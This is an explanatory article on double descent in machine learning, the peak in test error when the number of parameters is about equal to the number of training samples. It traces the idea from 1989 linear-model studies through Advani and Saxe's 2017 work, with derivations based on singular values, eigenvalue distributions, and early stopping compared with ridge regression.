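# How test error peaks when a neural network has about as many parameters as training samples

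## Samples, parameters and test error

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the function reproduces a collection of examples, called training samples. When training runs to the end with nothing to restrain it, the error on new data often falls at first as networks get larger, then rises to a peak when the network has about as many parameters as there are samples, and then falls again. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, trained networks with from 1 to 16,326 adjustable weights on 300 samples, and found that prolonged training did the most harm to those with about 300 weights.

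### Training error and test error

Each sample pairs an input x with a target y. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the target is the output that the network should give for it. With n samples, and with f(x) standing for the network's output, the training error is the average squared miss:

training error = (1/n) × [(y₁ − f(x₁))² + … + (yₙ − f(xₙ))²]

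The test error is the average of the same quantity over new samples from the same source. Many papers call it the generalisation error. Studies of classification often measure the share of wrong answers instead of squaring a difference.

Targets usually contain some random error. The standard model is y = f*(x) + ε, where f* is the rule to learn and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the rule divided by the strength of the noise, and it was 1 in the 300-sample experiment. In classification, the equivalent is label noise, which researchers often add on purpose. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) gave each training image a set probability of having a random wrong label. The wrong label stayed the same throughout training, so a large enough network could memorize it.

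Noise in the training data makes long training risky. The test error usually falls at first, while the network learns the rule, and may then rise as the network starts to fit the noise too, which is called overtraining. Early stopping ends training near the low point, which practitioners locate with samples kept out of the training set. It is one form of regularisation, which is anything that keeps training from fitting the data as closely as it could. Another form, weight decay, penalises large weights by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error. In linear regression, the same penalty is called ridge.

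### Counting parameters

Consider a network with one layer of H hidden units between its d inputs and its K outputs. Each hidden unit has a weight for every input plus a constant offset, which makes d + 1 parameters. Each output has a weight for every hidden unit plus an offset of its own, which makes H + 1. The total is

p = (d + 1)H + (H + 1)K

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained networks of this kind on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image had 784 pixels and showed one of ten digits, so d = 784, K = 10 and p = 795H + 10. A network with only 50 hidden units has 39,760 parameters.

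The count p includes only trained parameters. In the 300-sample experiment, the first layer's weights were random and fixed, and only the output weights were trained, so a network with 300 trained parameters had 300 hidden units. Advani and Saxe also trained both layers in another version. With 15 inputs and one output, each hidden unit then added 16 parameters, not counting offsets, so a network with about 19 hidden units had roughly 300 parameters. If test error were plotted against the number of hidden units, the peaks for the two versions would be far apart, even though both occur near p = n.

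Notation differs between papers. Advani and Saxe write P for the number of samples and N for the number of parameters, while other authors use N for samples. Here n is the number of samples, p the number of trained parameters, d the number of input dimensions and K the number of outputs. Physicists tend to plot n/p, which they call α, instead of the parameter-to-sample ratio p/n, so the largest networks are at the left of their charts.

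### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The improvement in test error after the peak is surprising in light of an older statistical idea, the division of error into bias and variance. If we draw many training sets of size n from the same source and train a fresh network on each, the networks will give somewhat different outputs at any one input x. Let f̄(x) be the average of these outputs. The bias at x is f̄(x) − f*(x), the difference between the average output and the rule's output. The variance is the average of (f(x) − f̄(x))², which measures how much the individual networks' outputs vary around their average.

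These two quantities account for all of the error that a better network could avoid. To see this, split a network's miss into two parts:

f(x) − f*(x) = [f(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f*(x)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares and a cross term. Averaged over training sets, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The noise in a new target adds σ², which no network can predict. Averaging over inputs as well gives the bias-variance decomposition:

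average test error = bias² + variance + σ²

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this derivation to neural networks and illustrated it with two extremes. A function chosen without looking at the data has no variance but probably a large bias. A curve drawn through every data point has no bias at those points, and its variance there equals the variance of the noise. In a much-cited sentence, they wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance," and they expected a network's bias to fall and its variance to rise as hidden units were added.

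Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the idea to 1952, when the statistician Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle", and lists seven textbooks that teach it. In the usual account, a very small model has a large bias, and adding parameters reduces it quickly. As the model grows further, the bias falls little while the variance keeps rising. Test error plotted against model size is therefore U-shaped, and the modeller's job is to find the size at which it is lowest. A standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which Belkin and colleagues quote, concludes that a model with no errors on its training samples has fitted them too closely and can be expected to do badly on new data.

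According to the U-curve, a network with more parameters than samples should already have high test error, because it can usually fit every target, including the noise. Adding parameters should raise the error further. Nakkiran and colleagues summarize this view as "larger models are worse."

There was decent evidence for the U. Neal cites measured examples in smoothing splines, decision trees, polynomial fits and methods that average the nearest data points. For linear regression, the variance averaged over the training inputs is σ²p/n, so it grows in proportion to p, the number of parameters. But the decomposition alone doesn't prove a trade-off, because its terms can add up to the test error without one rising when the other falls. Learning theory offered general bounds that grow with p for many kinds of network, but these are upper bounds, so the error can be low even when the bound is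 high. The evidence from networks was weaker still. In the handwritten-digit experiment of Geman and colleagues, the variance fell in the networks with the most hidden units, which they attributed to incomplete convergence and to stopping training early.

The formula for linear regression also requires the data to determine a unique fit, which is impossible once p exceeds n.

### Equations and unknowns

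The reason is easiest to see in a model whose output is a weighted sum of p features of the input. Linear regression has this form. So does a random-features model, a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, like the one in the 300-sample experiment. To fit a sample exactly, the weighted sum must equal the target, which is one linear equation in the weights. With n samples there are n equations in p unknowns, and school algebra gives three cases:

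- If p < n, there are more equations than unknowns. With noisy targets they contradict one another, and in general no exact fit exists. Least squares picks the single set of weights with the smallest training error.
- If p = n, there is exactly one exact fit, provided that none of the equations duplicates the others.
- If p > n, there are infinitely many. The weights can move in at least p − n independent directions without changing the output on any training sample.

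The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model first becomes able to fit its training data exactly. In this simple case it lies at p = n, and a model beyond it is overparameterised. A network with K outputs has to satisfy K equations per sample, so its threshold lies at nK parameters. For the 4,000 digit images that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units by the formula above, and Belkin and colleagues observed the threshold at nK. They noted that by the same calculation ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, may require about a billion parameters to reach the threshold. Many networks built for ImageNet had fewer, and were on the classical side of the threshold despite their size.

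When every layer learns, the equations are no longer linear, so comparing the number of parameters with the number of samples is only a rule of thumb. Even if an exact fit exists, the training method may not find it, or may find it only after a very long time.

Above the threshold, the training data no longer determine the model's predictions on new inputs. For example, a linear model with two weights can perfectly fit a single sample with input (1, 1) and target 2 using any pair of weights that adds up to 2, such as (1, 1) or (101, −99). Given the new input (1, 0), the first pair outputs 1 and the second outputs 101.

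The usual choice among exact fits is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that is (1, 1), with a sum of 2 against 20,002 for the other pair. Gradient descent, the standard training method, can find this solution without being explicitly set up to minimize the sum. It repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training error fastest, which in this example is always along (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1). Starting from (100, −100), it ends at (101, −99), because the difference between the weights doesn't affect the error on any training sample, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Lafon and Thomas (2021) prove more generally, in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, that gradient descent from zero with a small enough step converges to the minimum-norm solution in a linear model with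 independent samples and fewer samples than weights.

The model lacks this freedom at the threshold itself, where it has only one way to fit the data, however large the weights have to be. Nakkiran and colleagues offer the same intuition for deep networks. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its overall structure. A larger network has many exact fits, and training can find one that fits the noise with less damage.

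The older intuition partly holds at the training inputs. If we draw new targets at the same inputs, a model that fitted the old targets perfectly has an expected squared error of 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Half of this error comes from the noise the model memorised and half from the noise in the new targets. The notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) points out that this is true of every exact fit, so this error can't be used to distinguish good fits from bad ones. Exact fits differ in their error at new inputs, which is where the error peaks and then falls again.

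However, Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, warn that it is easy to construct models that fit the training data exactly but generalise poorly, even as parameters are added. Their simulations used the minimum-norm solution, with 32 samples and between 1 and 128 parameters. Test error fell again beyond 32 parameters in every simulation, but in one of them the lowest test error came from a small model that could not fit its training data exactly.

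### Three ways to cross the threshold

Belkin and colleagues gave the name "double descent" to the whole shape, a U followed by a peak and another fall. The name applies to three different curves, because a model can reach the threshold in three ways.

| Curve | What varies | What stays fixed | How it crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-wise | Number of parameters, p | Samples and training time | The model grows until it can fit the data |
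| Sample-wise | Number of samples, n | Model and training procedure | The data grow until the model can no longer fit them |
| Epoch-wise | Training time | Model and samples | Training lasts long enough to reach the fit |

The sample-wise curve crosses the peak in the opposite direction from the model-wise curve, because adding samples lowers the ratio of parameters to samples. A linear model with 300 parameters can fit 100 samples exactly in many ways, but it can fit 300 samples exactly in only one. Adding data up to 300 samples therefore moves the model towards the peak, and its test error can rise. Beyond 300 samples, the model has no exact fit and the error falls again.

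Training time is usually measured in epochs, or passes through the training set. A large network cannot fit its data after one epoch but may fit them almost perfectly after a thousand. Its test error can therefore fall, rise and fall again within a single training run, though the rise will look like ordinary overtraining to someone who stops measuring before the second fall.

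## The error peak in linear models, 1989 to 2000

Physicists and pattern-recognition researchers found the error peak in linear models about thirty years before Belkin and colleagues named the curve double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) dates the earliest demonstration to 1989. That year Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, of the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, trained a linear classifier on artificial data and plotted its test error against the number of samples. The error fell, rose to a peak and fell again as the number of samples grew, a pattern now called sample-wise double descent.

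Their classifier assigns the target +1 to one class and −1 to the other, fits the weights by least squares, and classifies a new input by the sign of the output. If there are fewer samples than weights, it uses the minimum-norm solution. The same matrix operation, the pseudo-inverse, gives the weights in both cases, so physicists called this the "pseudo-inverse solution". Pattern recognition researchers call the method the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant.

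Vallet, Cailton and Refregier's conference paper *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989) describes the puzzle as low accuracy on new inputs despite very high accuracy on the training set. The researchers linked the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, each of which measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction. They proposed two remedies, one linear and one that used a two-layer network.

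Opper, Kinzel and two co-authors published the first theory of the peak in 1990. They let the number of weights p go to infinity while holding n/p fixed. According to Loog and colleagues, Opper's group proved that in particular settings the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as n/p moves away from 1, where its error peaks. The group found no such peak for a related classifier, the perceptron of optimal stability.

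### Krogh and Hertz on training time and noise

Krogh and Hertz worked out how test error changes during training in their 1990 paper *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*. They trained a "student", a linear model with p weights, to copy a "teacher", another linear model with fixed weights. The inputs were random strings of +1s and −1s. They scaled the test error so that an untrained student, with all its weights at zero, has an error of 1.

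Without noise, the test error has no peak. A fully trained model has an error of 1 − n/p when n is below p and zero error when n is above p. This error comes from the directions that gradient descent leaves unchanged, which make up a fraction 1 − n/p of all directions.

However, training takes very long to converge when n is close to p. Krogh and Hertz found that the training time is proportional to 1/(1 − √(n/p))², which in their units is about 12 at n/p = 0.5 and about 9,900 at n/p = 0.98. At exactly n = p, the error shrinks only as the inverse square root of training time.

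Krogh and Hertz added random noise to the weight updates, not to the targets, and found an extra error that grows without limit, in proportion to 1/(√(n/p) − 1), as n falls towards p. When n is below p, the noise also accumulates throughout training in the directions that the data don't constrain, because nothing pulls the weights back. They later extended the analysis to errors in the training examples in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992).

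### Duin's curves on real data

The physicists varied the number of samples, while Robert Duin, a pattern-recognition researcher at Delft University of Technology, varied the number of features, the measurements that make up each input. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, so this also varies p. Loog and colleagues credit Duin's *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (2000) with the first curves of this kind on real-world data, and find them quite similar to those that Belkin and colleagues published in 2019.

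According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), Duin was possibly also the first to plot the error as a surface over the numbers of samples and features. Sample-wise and model-wise curves are slices through this surface in different directions, and both cross the same ridge, near the line where the two numbers are equal.

*Trunks example*, on Duin's website 37steps, clearly demonstrates the model-wise version of the peak. The two classes differ less in each successive feature, so the later features are almost pure noise. The pseudo-Fisher classifier's error peaks sharply at exactly 50 features, which equals the number of objects. The classifier relies on correlations between features, and although the features in this problem are uncorrelated, some correlations appear by chance in a small data set.

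In *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* (1999), Skurichina and Duin describe a sample-wise double descent, with the highest error where the number of samples n equals the number of features p. They lowered the error of classifiers at this peak by adding features that carried no information. These features help because they raise p and so move the classifier away from n = p. This drop in error is the second descent of the model-wise curve, though they presented it as regularisation.

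In 1998, Raudys and Duin gave an explanation of the peak for finite samples. As Viering and Loog report it, the error has three approximate components. Two shrink as samples are added, because the class averages become more accurate and the pseudo-inverse ignores fewer dimensions. The third grows, because the classifier must estimate more eigenvalues from the same data and estimates them less accurately. The classifier divides by these eigenvalues, many of which are small, so a slight misestimate has a large effect.

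### Why dividing by small numbers produces the peak

Two weights are enough to see this happen. Suppose the rule is that the output equals the sum of the two inputs, so the correct weights are (1, 1). The samples arrive one at a time:

1. The input (1, 1) should have the target 2, but noise makes it 2.1. The minimum-norm fit is (1.05, 1.05), which is nearly right.
2. The input (1, 1.1) has the correct target, 2.1. The only weights that fit both samples are (2.1, 0).
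3. The input (1, −1) has the correct target, 0. No weights fit all three samples, and least squares gives about (1.03, 1.02).

For the new input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1, the three fits output 1.05, 0 and 1.02. Adding the second sample caused the large error in the second fit, even though that sample's target was exactly right. The first two inputs differ by only 0.1, and this difference alone determines how the second fit divides the total between the weights. An error of 0.1 in a target is divided by this difference of 0.1, which produces an error of about 1 in a weight.

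The general case works the same way. The training inputs form a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and the targets are y = Xβ* + ε, where β* holds the rule's weights and ε is the noise. The singular value decomposition of X gives a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of inputs, each with a singular value sᵢ. The square of sᵢ is the sum of the training inputs' squared components along vᵢ, so a small sᵢ means the training inputs barely vary in that direction. Each vᵢ also has a partner uᵢ, a list of n numbers whose squares sum to one. A weight of 1 along vᵢ produces the outputs sᵢuᵢ on the training set.

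Let bᵢ be the rule's weight along vᵢ. The part of the targets that follows the pattern uᵢ is then

uᵢ·y = sᵢbᵢ + uᵢ·ε

To recover the weight, least squares divides by sᵢ:

fitted weight along vᵢ = bᵢ + (uᵢ·ε)/sᵢ

The rule's part comes out correctly, and the noise comes out divided by the singular value. A new input x has a component x·vᵢ in this direction, so the total effect of the noise on the prediction is

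Σ (x·vᵢ)(uᵢ·ε)/sᵢ

with the sum running over all directions whose singular value isn't zero. When n < p there is one more source of error. At least p − n directions have a singular value of exactly zero, the minimum-norm solution gives them no weight, and the model misses whatever the rule does there. A singular value of zero is therefore fairly harmless, because the model ignores that direction. Values just above zero are the dangerous ones.

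Small singular values are also likely when the number of samples, n, is close to the number of parameters, p. Suppose p = 100 and the entries of each input are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Each input then has a length of about 10. The first 99 inputs leave one direction in which none of them has a component. The hundredth input's component in that direction is a random number, usually smaller than 1 in absolute value. The same is true of each input relative to the other 99, so the smallest singular value is at most the smallest absolute value among these 100 components. With 200 inputs, many samples have a component in every direction, and no singular value is near zero.

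*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves a general theorem for the model-wise case. Adding a feature can never raise the smallest singular value when there are fewer features than samples, and can never lower it once there are at least as many. This holds for any data and any added feature. The smallest singular value is therefore lowest at n = p, although the theorem doesn't determine how low it is there.

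### The size of the peak

For Gaussian inputs the average error has an exact formula. The excess error is the test error minus the unavoidable σ². Squaring the prediction error and averaging over the noise and over new inputs gives σ² times the sum of 1/sᵢ², plus the error from the directions that the model has not seen. Standard results on Gaussian matrices supply the average of that sum. With r² for the squared length of β*, the expected excess error is

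σ²p/(n − p − 1) when n > p + 1

r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) when n < p − 1

The term r²(1 − n/p) is Krogh and Hertz's result without noise. Their formula for the extra error from noisy weight updates also sums the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values up to a constant. So the error from noisy updates and the error from noisy targets both diverge at n = p for the same reason.

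The table is for a model with p = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. It approximates the smallest singular value as the difference between √n and √p, which follows from Krogh and Hertz's formula for the smallest eigenvalue of a large system.

| Samples, n | Smallest singular value | Error from unseen directions | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
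| 50 | 2.9 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 102 | 0.10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 110 | 0.49 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A single direction with a singular value of 0.1 adds 0.2/0.1² = 20 to the excess error, about as much as the total excess error at 98 or 102 samples. At 99, 100 and 101 samples the average is infinite. Any one training set gives a finite error, but a few sets have singular values so close to zero that their errors make the average infinite.

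A model that always outputs zero has an excess error of 1 here, and the trained model has about twice that at 90 samples. The trained model's excess error falls from 1 with no data to 0.70 at about 55 samples, and after the peak it does not fall below 0.70 again until about 130 samples. Doubling the data from 55 samples to 110 would triple the excess error.

The noise level affects the height of the peak but not its position. With σ² = 0, the excess error falls linearly to zero at n = p. If σ² is as large as r², the error rises from the first sample up to the peak. In both cases the model can express the rule, since both are linear. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, single this out as unusual, because several other ways in which more data can increase error require a model that cannot express the rule.

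These numbers depend on inputs that vary equally in every direction, which real inputs rarely do. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) gives a proof for large n and p under the same assumption, but acknowledges that such inputs often have little practical use in modern machine learning. The location of the peak can also shift. In *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, Li and Sonthalia (2024) constructed two least-squares problems whose error peaks when there are more samples than parameters.

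### Removing the causes one at a time

In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked the derivation by fitting linear regressions to one synthetic data set and three real, public ones, on Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy by country. They chose the real data sets because these were easy to obtain. Each data set had a fixed number of features, so they varied the number of samples. The test error spiked at n = p in all four, and in the real data sets the smallest non-zero singular value was lowest near the same point.

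The noise term in the prediction error is a product of three factors, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the peak needs all of them to be large together. They removed each in turn:

- **Small singular values in the training inputs.** They chose a cutoff and set every singular value below it to zero, so that the model ignored those directions.
- **Test inputs that vary in the poorly covered directions.** They projected the test inputs onto the directions in which the training inputs varied most.
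- **Targets that even the best linear model cannot match.** They fitted a linear model to the entire data set and replaced every target with that model's output, which made the relationship exactly linear.

In the 2023 paper, each of these changes prevented the peak in every data set. A revised version, published on ICLR Blogposts in 2024, reports that the first two changes shrink or remove the peak, and that exactly linear targets remove it entirely. *Double descent in quantum kernel methods* (2025) repeats the three tests on data encoded in quantum states, with the same outcome, and finds a more pronounced peak when the cutoff for singular values is lower.

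Because the three factors are multiplied together, the term disappears if any one of them is zero. The experiments show that all three are present in ordinary data sets, and that this one term accounts for the spike in test error there. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately made the peak worse by shifting the errors in the training targets towards the pattern that belongs to the smallest singular value. This raised the test error between tenfold and a thousandfold and left the training error unchanged.

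The mismatch between the model and the targets need not be random. A linear model fitted to a curved relationship leaves errors that act like noise, and so does a model that lacks a relevant feature. Bös (1995) reported a related effect in *A Realizable Learning Task which Exhibits Overfitting*. He trained a single-layer network to imitate another of identical design, without noise, and observed overfitting when the output function was strongly nonlinear.

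The tests concern only the spike. Whether the error beyond it is low depends on the unseen directions. With fewer samples than parameters, the test error was low for house prices, diabetes and the synthetic data, but not for life expectancy.

### What researchers knew about oversized networks

In the 1990s, practitioners often trained neural networks with far more weights than samples and got good results, although theory seemed to require that the number of samples grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. The theory's usual measure of a class of models was the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters (van Erven, 2024, *Machine Learning Theory 2024 Lecture 7*).

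Steve Lawrence, C. Lee Giles and Ah Chung Tsoi studied how network size affects test error in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996). They used a task whose lowest possible training error they knew, and gave networks of different sizes the same maximum number of training updates. In some cases, networks larger than the task required reached lower training and test error. In a face-recognition example, a network with many more parameters than training points did better on new faces than smaller networks. They suggested that the cause lay in how well training converged, since none of their networks found the optimal solution but the large ones could get closer.

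Peter Bartlett offered a theoretical reason in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern Classification with Neural Networks* (1998), whose subtitle states that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network. He considered two-layer networks in which the absolute weights of each unit sum to at most A. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, he proved that the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at most an estimate based on the training error plus

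A³ × √(log d / n)

where d is the number of input dimensions. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a network can grow without limit as long as its weights stay small. As a numerical guarantee the bound is weak. With A = 10, d = 100 and n = 1,000 the second term is about 68, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Its value lay in identifying a quantity other than p that could control the error, and in giving a reason for weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small.

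### Why the two lines of work did not meet

The peak in linear models is consistent with Bartlett's result, because the error peaks where the weights are largest. In the example with 100 parameters, the expected sum of squared weights is about 0.7 at 50 samples, 21 at 102 samples and 1.2 at 200 samples. But an upper bound in terms of A does not single out n = p, so a researcher who knew only Bartlett's theorem would have had no reason to look there.

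The way people trained networks probably also hid the peak. The pseudo-inverse directly computes the weights that training would eventually reach, while Lawrence and his co-authors stopped after a set number of updates. By Krogh and Hertz's formula, a linear model at n/p = 0.98 takes about 850 times as long to converge as one at n/p = 0.5. Training that stops earlier has not yet fitted the noise in the directions that converge most slowly, so using a fixed number of updates flattens the error curve most where the peak would be.

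The linear results also seemed unrelated to network size. In the physicists' models the number of weights equalled the number of inputs, so a larger model needed more inputs, whereas a neural network can grow by adding hidden units while its inputs stay the same. And those who found the peak mostly treated it as a defect to repair. Vallet and his co-authors used the word "solving" in their title, Skurichina and Duin wrote about regularisation, and Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, showed that a penalty on weights reduces the effect of noisy targets. Once such repairs worked, few people had a reason to ask how well a model without them could perform far beyond the peak.

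The word "peaking" added to the confusion. In pattern recognition it usually meant that test error falls and then rises as features are added, so Viering and Loog have to distinguish this U-curve from the sharp error peak at n = p. *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier* (Jain and Raudys, 1992) reviewed peaking for both added features and added neurons. Duin taught the U-curve for 25 years and told hundreds of students to avoid having many features relative to the number of samples. On his web page *curse of dimensionality*, he recalls that nobody ever complained. He stopped teaching the U-curve after neural networks and support vector machines kept giving good results in applications that went against this advice.

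## Gradient descent and network size, 2017

In 2017, Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe of Harvard University used the linear theory to study how large a neural network should be for a given amount of data. They were motivated partly by VGG, an image-recognition network with 155 million parameters that works well on new images after training on only 1.2 million. Advani and Saxe derived the test error of a linear model at every point in training, then ran simulations to see which results also hold for networks with a hidden layer. The 2020 journal version, with Haim Sompolinsky as third author, also explains when a large network outperforms a small one.

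### Test error over training time

Advani and Saxe used the same kind of linear teacher and student as Krogh and Hertz, but put the noise in the targets, with variance σ². The teacher's weights are random with variance σ_w², so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is σ_w²/σ². Each input consists of p Gaussian numbers with variance 1/p, so its length is about 1.

The student learns by gradient descent in very small steps, and every step uses the same n samples. Overtraining depends on this repetition, because a student given new samples at each step could not fit the noise in any particular one.

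As in the previous section, let vᵢ be the perpendicular directions that the singular value decomposition of the training inputs provides, and let λᵢ = sᵢ² be the corresponding eigenvalues. The weights along different directions do not affect one another during training. Along vᵢ, the weight moves towards its least-squares value at a speed proportional to λᵢ, and by time t it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λᵢt) of the distance. If the student's initial weights have variance σ₀², the average squared error of its weight along vᵢ is

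(σ_w² + σ₀²) e^(−2λᵢt) + (σ²/λᵢ)(1 − e^(−λᵢt))²

The test error is the average of this quantity over all p directions, plus the unavoidable σ².

The part with σ_w² is what the student has yet to learn, and it shrinks to zero unless λᵢ is zero. The part with σ² is the noise the student has fitted, and it grows from zero to σ²/λᵢ. The same division by a small number produces the peak in least squares. A small eigenvalue therefore adds the most error in the end, but that error builds up slowly. The table applies the formula to a student that starts with all its weights at zero, with σ_w² = 1 and an SNR of 5. The learning rate sets the unit of time.

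| Eigenvalue, λ | Error at t = 5 | Error after full training | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No effect |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.9 |

At t = 5, the student has learned nearly everything it can along the directions with large eigenvalues. It has learned very little along the direction with λ = 0.01, where the error is slightly below its initial value of 1. Full training would raise that error to 20.

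### The distribution of eigenvalues

How much a model overtrains therefore depends on how many of its eigenvalues are small. When n and p are both large, the answer depends only on their ratio. The eigenvalues follow a distribution that the mathematicians Marchenko and Pastur published in 1967, with density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ)

between the edges λ₋ = (√(n/p) − 1)² and λ₊ = (√(n/p) + 1)². If n is smaller than p, a fraction 1 − n/p of the eigenvalues is also exactly zero.

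| n/p | Share of eigenvalues at zero | Lower edge, λ₋ | Upper edge, λ₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Half | 0.086 | 2.9 |
| 1 | None | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | None | 0.17 | 5.8 |

With half or twice as many samples as parameters, there is a gap between zero and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which Advani and Saxe call the eigengap. When the two numbers are equal (n = p), the gap closes, and the density of eigenvalues grows without limit near zero. About 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01, so a model with 300 weights has about 19 directions along which full training leads to an error of 20 or more.

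The test error at n/p = 1/2 and n/p = 2 rises only slightly after its lowest point and then settles, but at n = p it keeps rising. There, with an SNR of 5, the excess error is about 1.3 at t = 100 and about 4.1 at t = 1,000, and it grows roughly as the square root of the training time. The peak at n = p is therefore low after a short training run and gets taller with longer training. Simulations by Advani and Saxe with 300 weights, repeated 20 times at each of the three ratios, closely matched the formula.

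The same distribution appears for many kinds of independent random inputs besides Gaussian ones, as long as extreme values are rare. Advani and Saxe acknowledge in the journal version that strongly correlated inputs can deviate substantially from it.

### Why larger networks overtrain less

Once p exceeds n, two things protect a model from overtraining as it grows.

Gradient descent does not change the weights along directions with an eigenvalue of zero, which Advani and Saxe call the frozen subspace. Each individual weight usually still changes during training, so the frozen directions become visible only after a rotation to the directions vᵢ. A model trained on 300 samples learns along at most 300 directions, whether it has 400 parameters or 40,000, so the extra parameters do not give it more directions in which to fit noise.

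The eigengap also widens. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.086 when p is twice n, 0.25 at four times n and 0.81 at a hundred times n. The fitted noise along each direction ends at σ²/λ, so a wider gap lowers its maximum. Averaged over all directions, the noise adds σ² to the test error when p is twice n, a third of σ² at four times n and about a hundredth of σ² at a hundred times n.

However, a larger linear model does not necessarily predict better, because it also has more inputs, and more of the rule lies in the frozen directions. Advani and Saxe needed to simulate networks with a hidden layer to find out whether size helps when the task stays the same.

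### Why the initial weights should be small

The frozen subspace has a disadvantage too, because the student's initial weights along those directions are still there at the end of training. When the noise is low and the student is regularised as well as possible, the test error is approximately

- (σ_w² + σ₀²)(1 − n/p) + σ² if n < p
- σ√(σ_w² + σ₀²) + σ² if n = p
- σ²n/(n − p) if n > p

The initial variance σ₀² doesn't appear in the formula for n > p, because with enough samples training eventually removes the effect of the initial weights. With fewer samples than parameters, the error grows linearly with σ₀². If n is half of p and the initial weights are as large as the teacher's, the frozen directions contribute an error of σ_w², equal to the error of a student that always outputs zero. At n = p no direction is frozen, but large initial weights still increase the error because training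 has to stop before their effect is gone.

Advani and Saxe also studied linear networks with several layers. The output of such a network is still a weighted sum of its inputs, but the layers' weights multiply one another, so the training equations are no longer linear. For small initial weights, they reduced these equations to the ones for a single layer, except that a common factor, which starts small and grows, multiplies the learning speed in every direction. A deep network with small initial weights is therefore slow to start learning. Large initial weights speed up training but remain in the frozen directions, where they can increase the test error.

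### Early stopping compared with a weight penalty

The formula for the error along a single direction also gives the best time to stop. For a student that starts at zero, it is

t = ln(1 + SNR × λ) / λ

At that moment the weight has reached a fraction λ/(λ + 1/SNR) of its least-squares value. Ridge regression with a penalty of strength γ shrinks the same weight to a fraction λ/(λ + γ). So if we could stop training each direction at its own best time, we would get the same result as ridge regression with γ = 1/SNR. When the rule, the noise and the inputs are all Gaussian, no method has a lower average test error than ridge regression with this penalty.

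In practice, training stops in all directions at once, which adds little to the test error. Since ln(1 + x) is never larger than x, no direction has a best stopping time later than t = SNR, which is 5 in the table above. Training would ideally stop sooner in the directions with large eigenvalues, but continuing adds little error there. Advani and Saxe calculated that, at an SNR of 5, the best single stopping time gives a test error within 3% of that from the best penalty at every ratio of samples to parameters. The gap between the two methods is largest near n = p, where the eigenvalues are most spread out. With large initial weights, early stopping no longer performs this well.

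The best stopping time for training grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), because cleaner data contain less noise to fit. At an SNR of 100, the best stopping time is longest near n = p, where even directions with small eigenvalues become worth learning.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved a similar guarantee for any training inputs in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Averaged over possible true rules with no direction favoured, gradient descent stopped at the best time has at most 1.2147 times the excess error of ridge regression with the best penalty. In their simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was only 1.0036.

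Averaging over rules matters here because real rules may well favour some directions over others. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with ridge regression on individual problems, assuming only that a linear model can express the rule. The excess error of gradient descent was always at most a constant multiple of ridge's, while ridge could be far worse than gradient descent even with the best possible penalty. So the penalty that Advani and Saxe used as their standard is unbeatable only for rules like theirs, with random weights of equal variance in every direction.

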